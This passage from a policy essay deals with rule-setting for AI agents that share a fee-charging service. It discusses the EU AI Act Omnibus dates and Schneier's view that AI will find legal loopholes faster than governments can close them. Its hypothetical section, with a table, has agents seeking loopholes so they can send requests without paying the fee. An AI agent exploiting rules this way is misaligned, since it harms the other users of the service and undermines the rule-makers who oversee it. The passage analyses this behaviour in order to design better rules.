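The operator can also abuse the power to change rules quickly. If it can change the shared service's terms overnight, it can raise the fee to the level that earns it the most and stop refunding the money before most principals notice. Slow procedures with published drafts and hearings give the people affected time to object. Törnberg's experiments show whether agents kept to a goal but not whether the goal was legitimate, so they can't replace these procedures.

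Frequent changes also discourage people from adapting to a rule. Suppose a $600 tool would cut a principal's fees by $100 a month. If the fee is permanent, the tool pays for itself in six months. If there is a 20% chance each month that the service drops the fee, the principal can expect only five months of savings, or $500, and won't buy the tool.

The EU faced a similar choice with the Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start when the standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to pass another law or enforce duties that companies still can't easily meet.

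### Will agents find loopholes faster than anyone can close them?

The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in 2021 that AI systems will find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules much faster than governments can close them. Governments are already slow to close the loopholes that people find. In October 2014 Ireland announced that it would end the "double Irish", an arrangement that US companies used to avoid tax on their profits, but it let existing users keep the arrangement until the end of 2020.

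Suppose agents on the shared service look for loopholes that let them send requests without paying the fee. While a loophole is open, they go back to 10 requests each, and total earnings fall from 3,025 to 1,000. Once the service closes it, they start looking for another.

| Days to find a gap | Days to close it | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 2,736 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,759 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2,736 |
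| 30 | 1,000 | 1,059 |

Agents that search ten times faster do a lot of damage, but a service that also works ten times faster cancels it out. A rule that takes 1,000 days to amend does almost no good even against the slower agents.

The calculation assumes that the agents never run out of gaps. If the rule has only twenty, and the service closes each one in five days, the agents can cause at most 100 days of congestion however fast they search. The service could reduce the congestion further by having its own agents search the rule for gaps before it takes effect.

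Schneier expects governments to be able to use AI this way too. In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues set the goal of building Shelter Check, a program that would search tax bills and rulings for loopholes before they became law.

Such tools speed up only part of the work. Suppose a law takes 1,000 days to amend, and officials need 100 of those days to notice the gap and the rest to negotiate and pass the amendment. An agent that spots the gap at once raises the average total only from 1,059 to 1,065. Legislatures can save more time by setting a rule's purpose and limits in law and letting a regulator or platform adjust the details, although this brings back the danger of capture.

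They can also write rules that cover gaps nobody has found yet. In 2010 the US Congress wrote into the tax code that a transaction with no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax gets no tax benefit. A similar rule for the shared service would bar any method of sending requests that serves only to avoid the fee. It would not need an update for each new trick, but someone would have to judge each case, and honest principals would be less sure what they were allowed to do.
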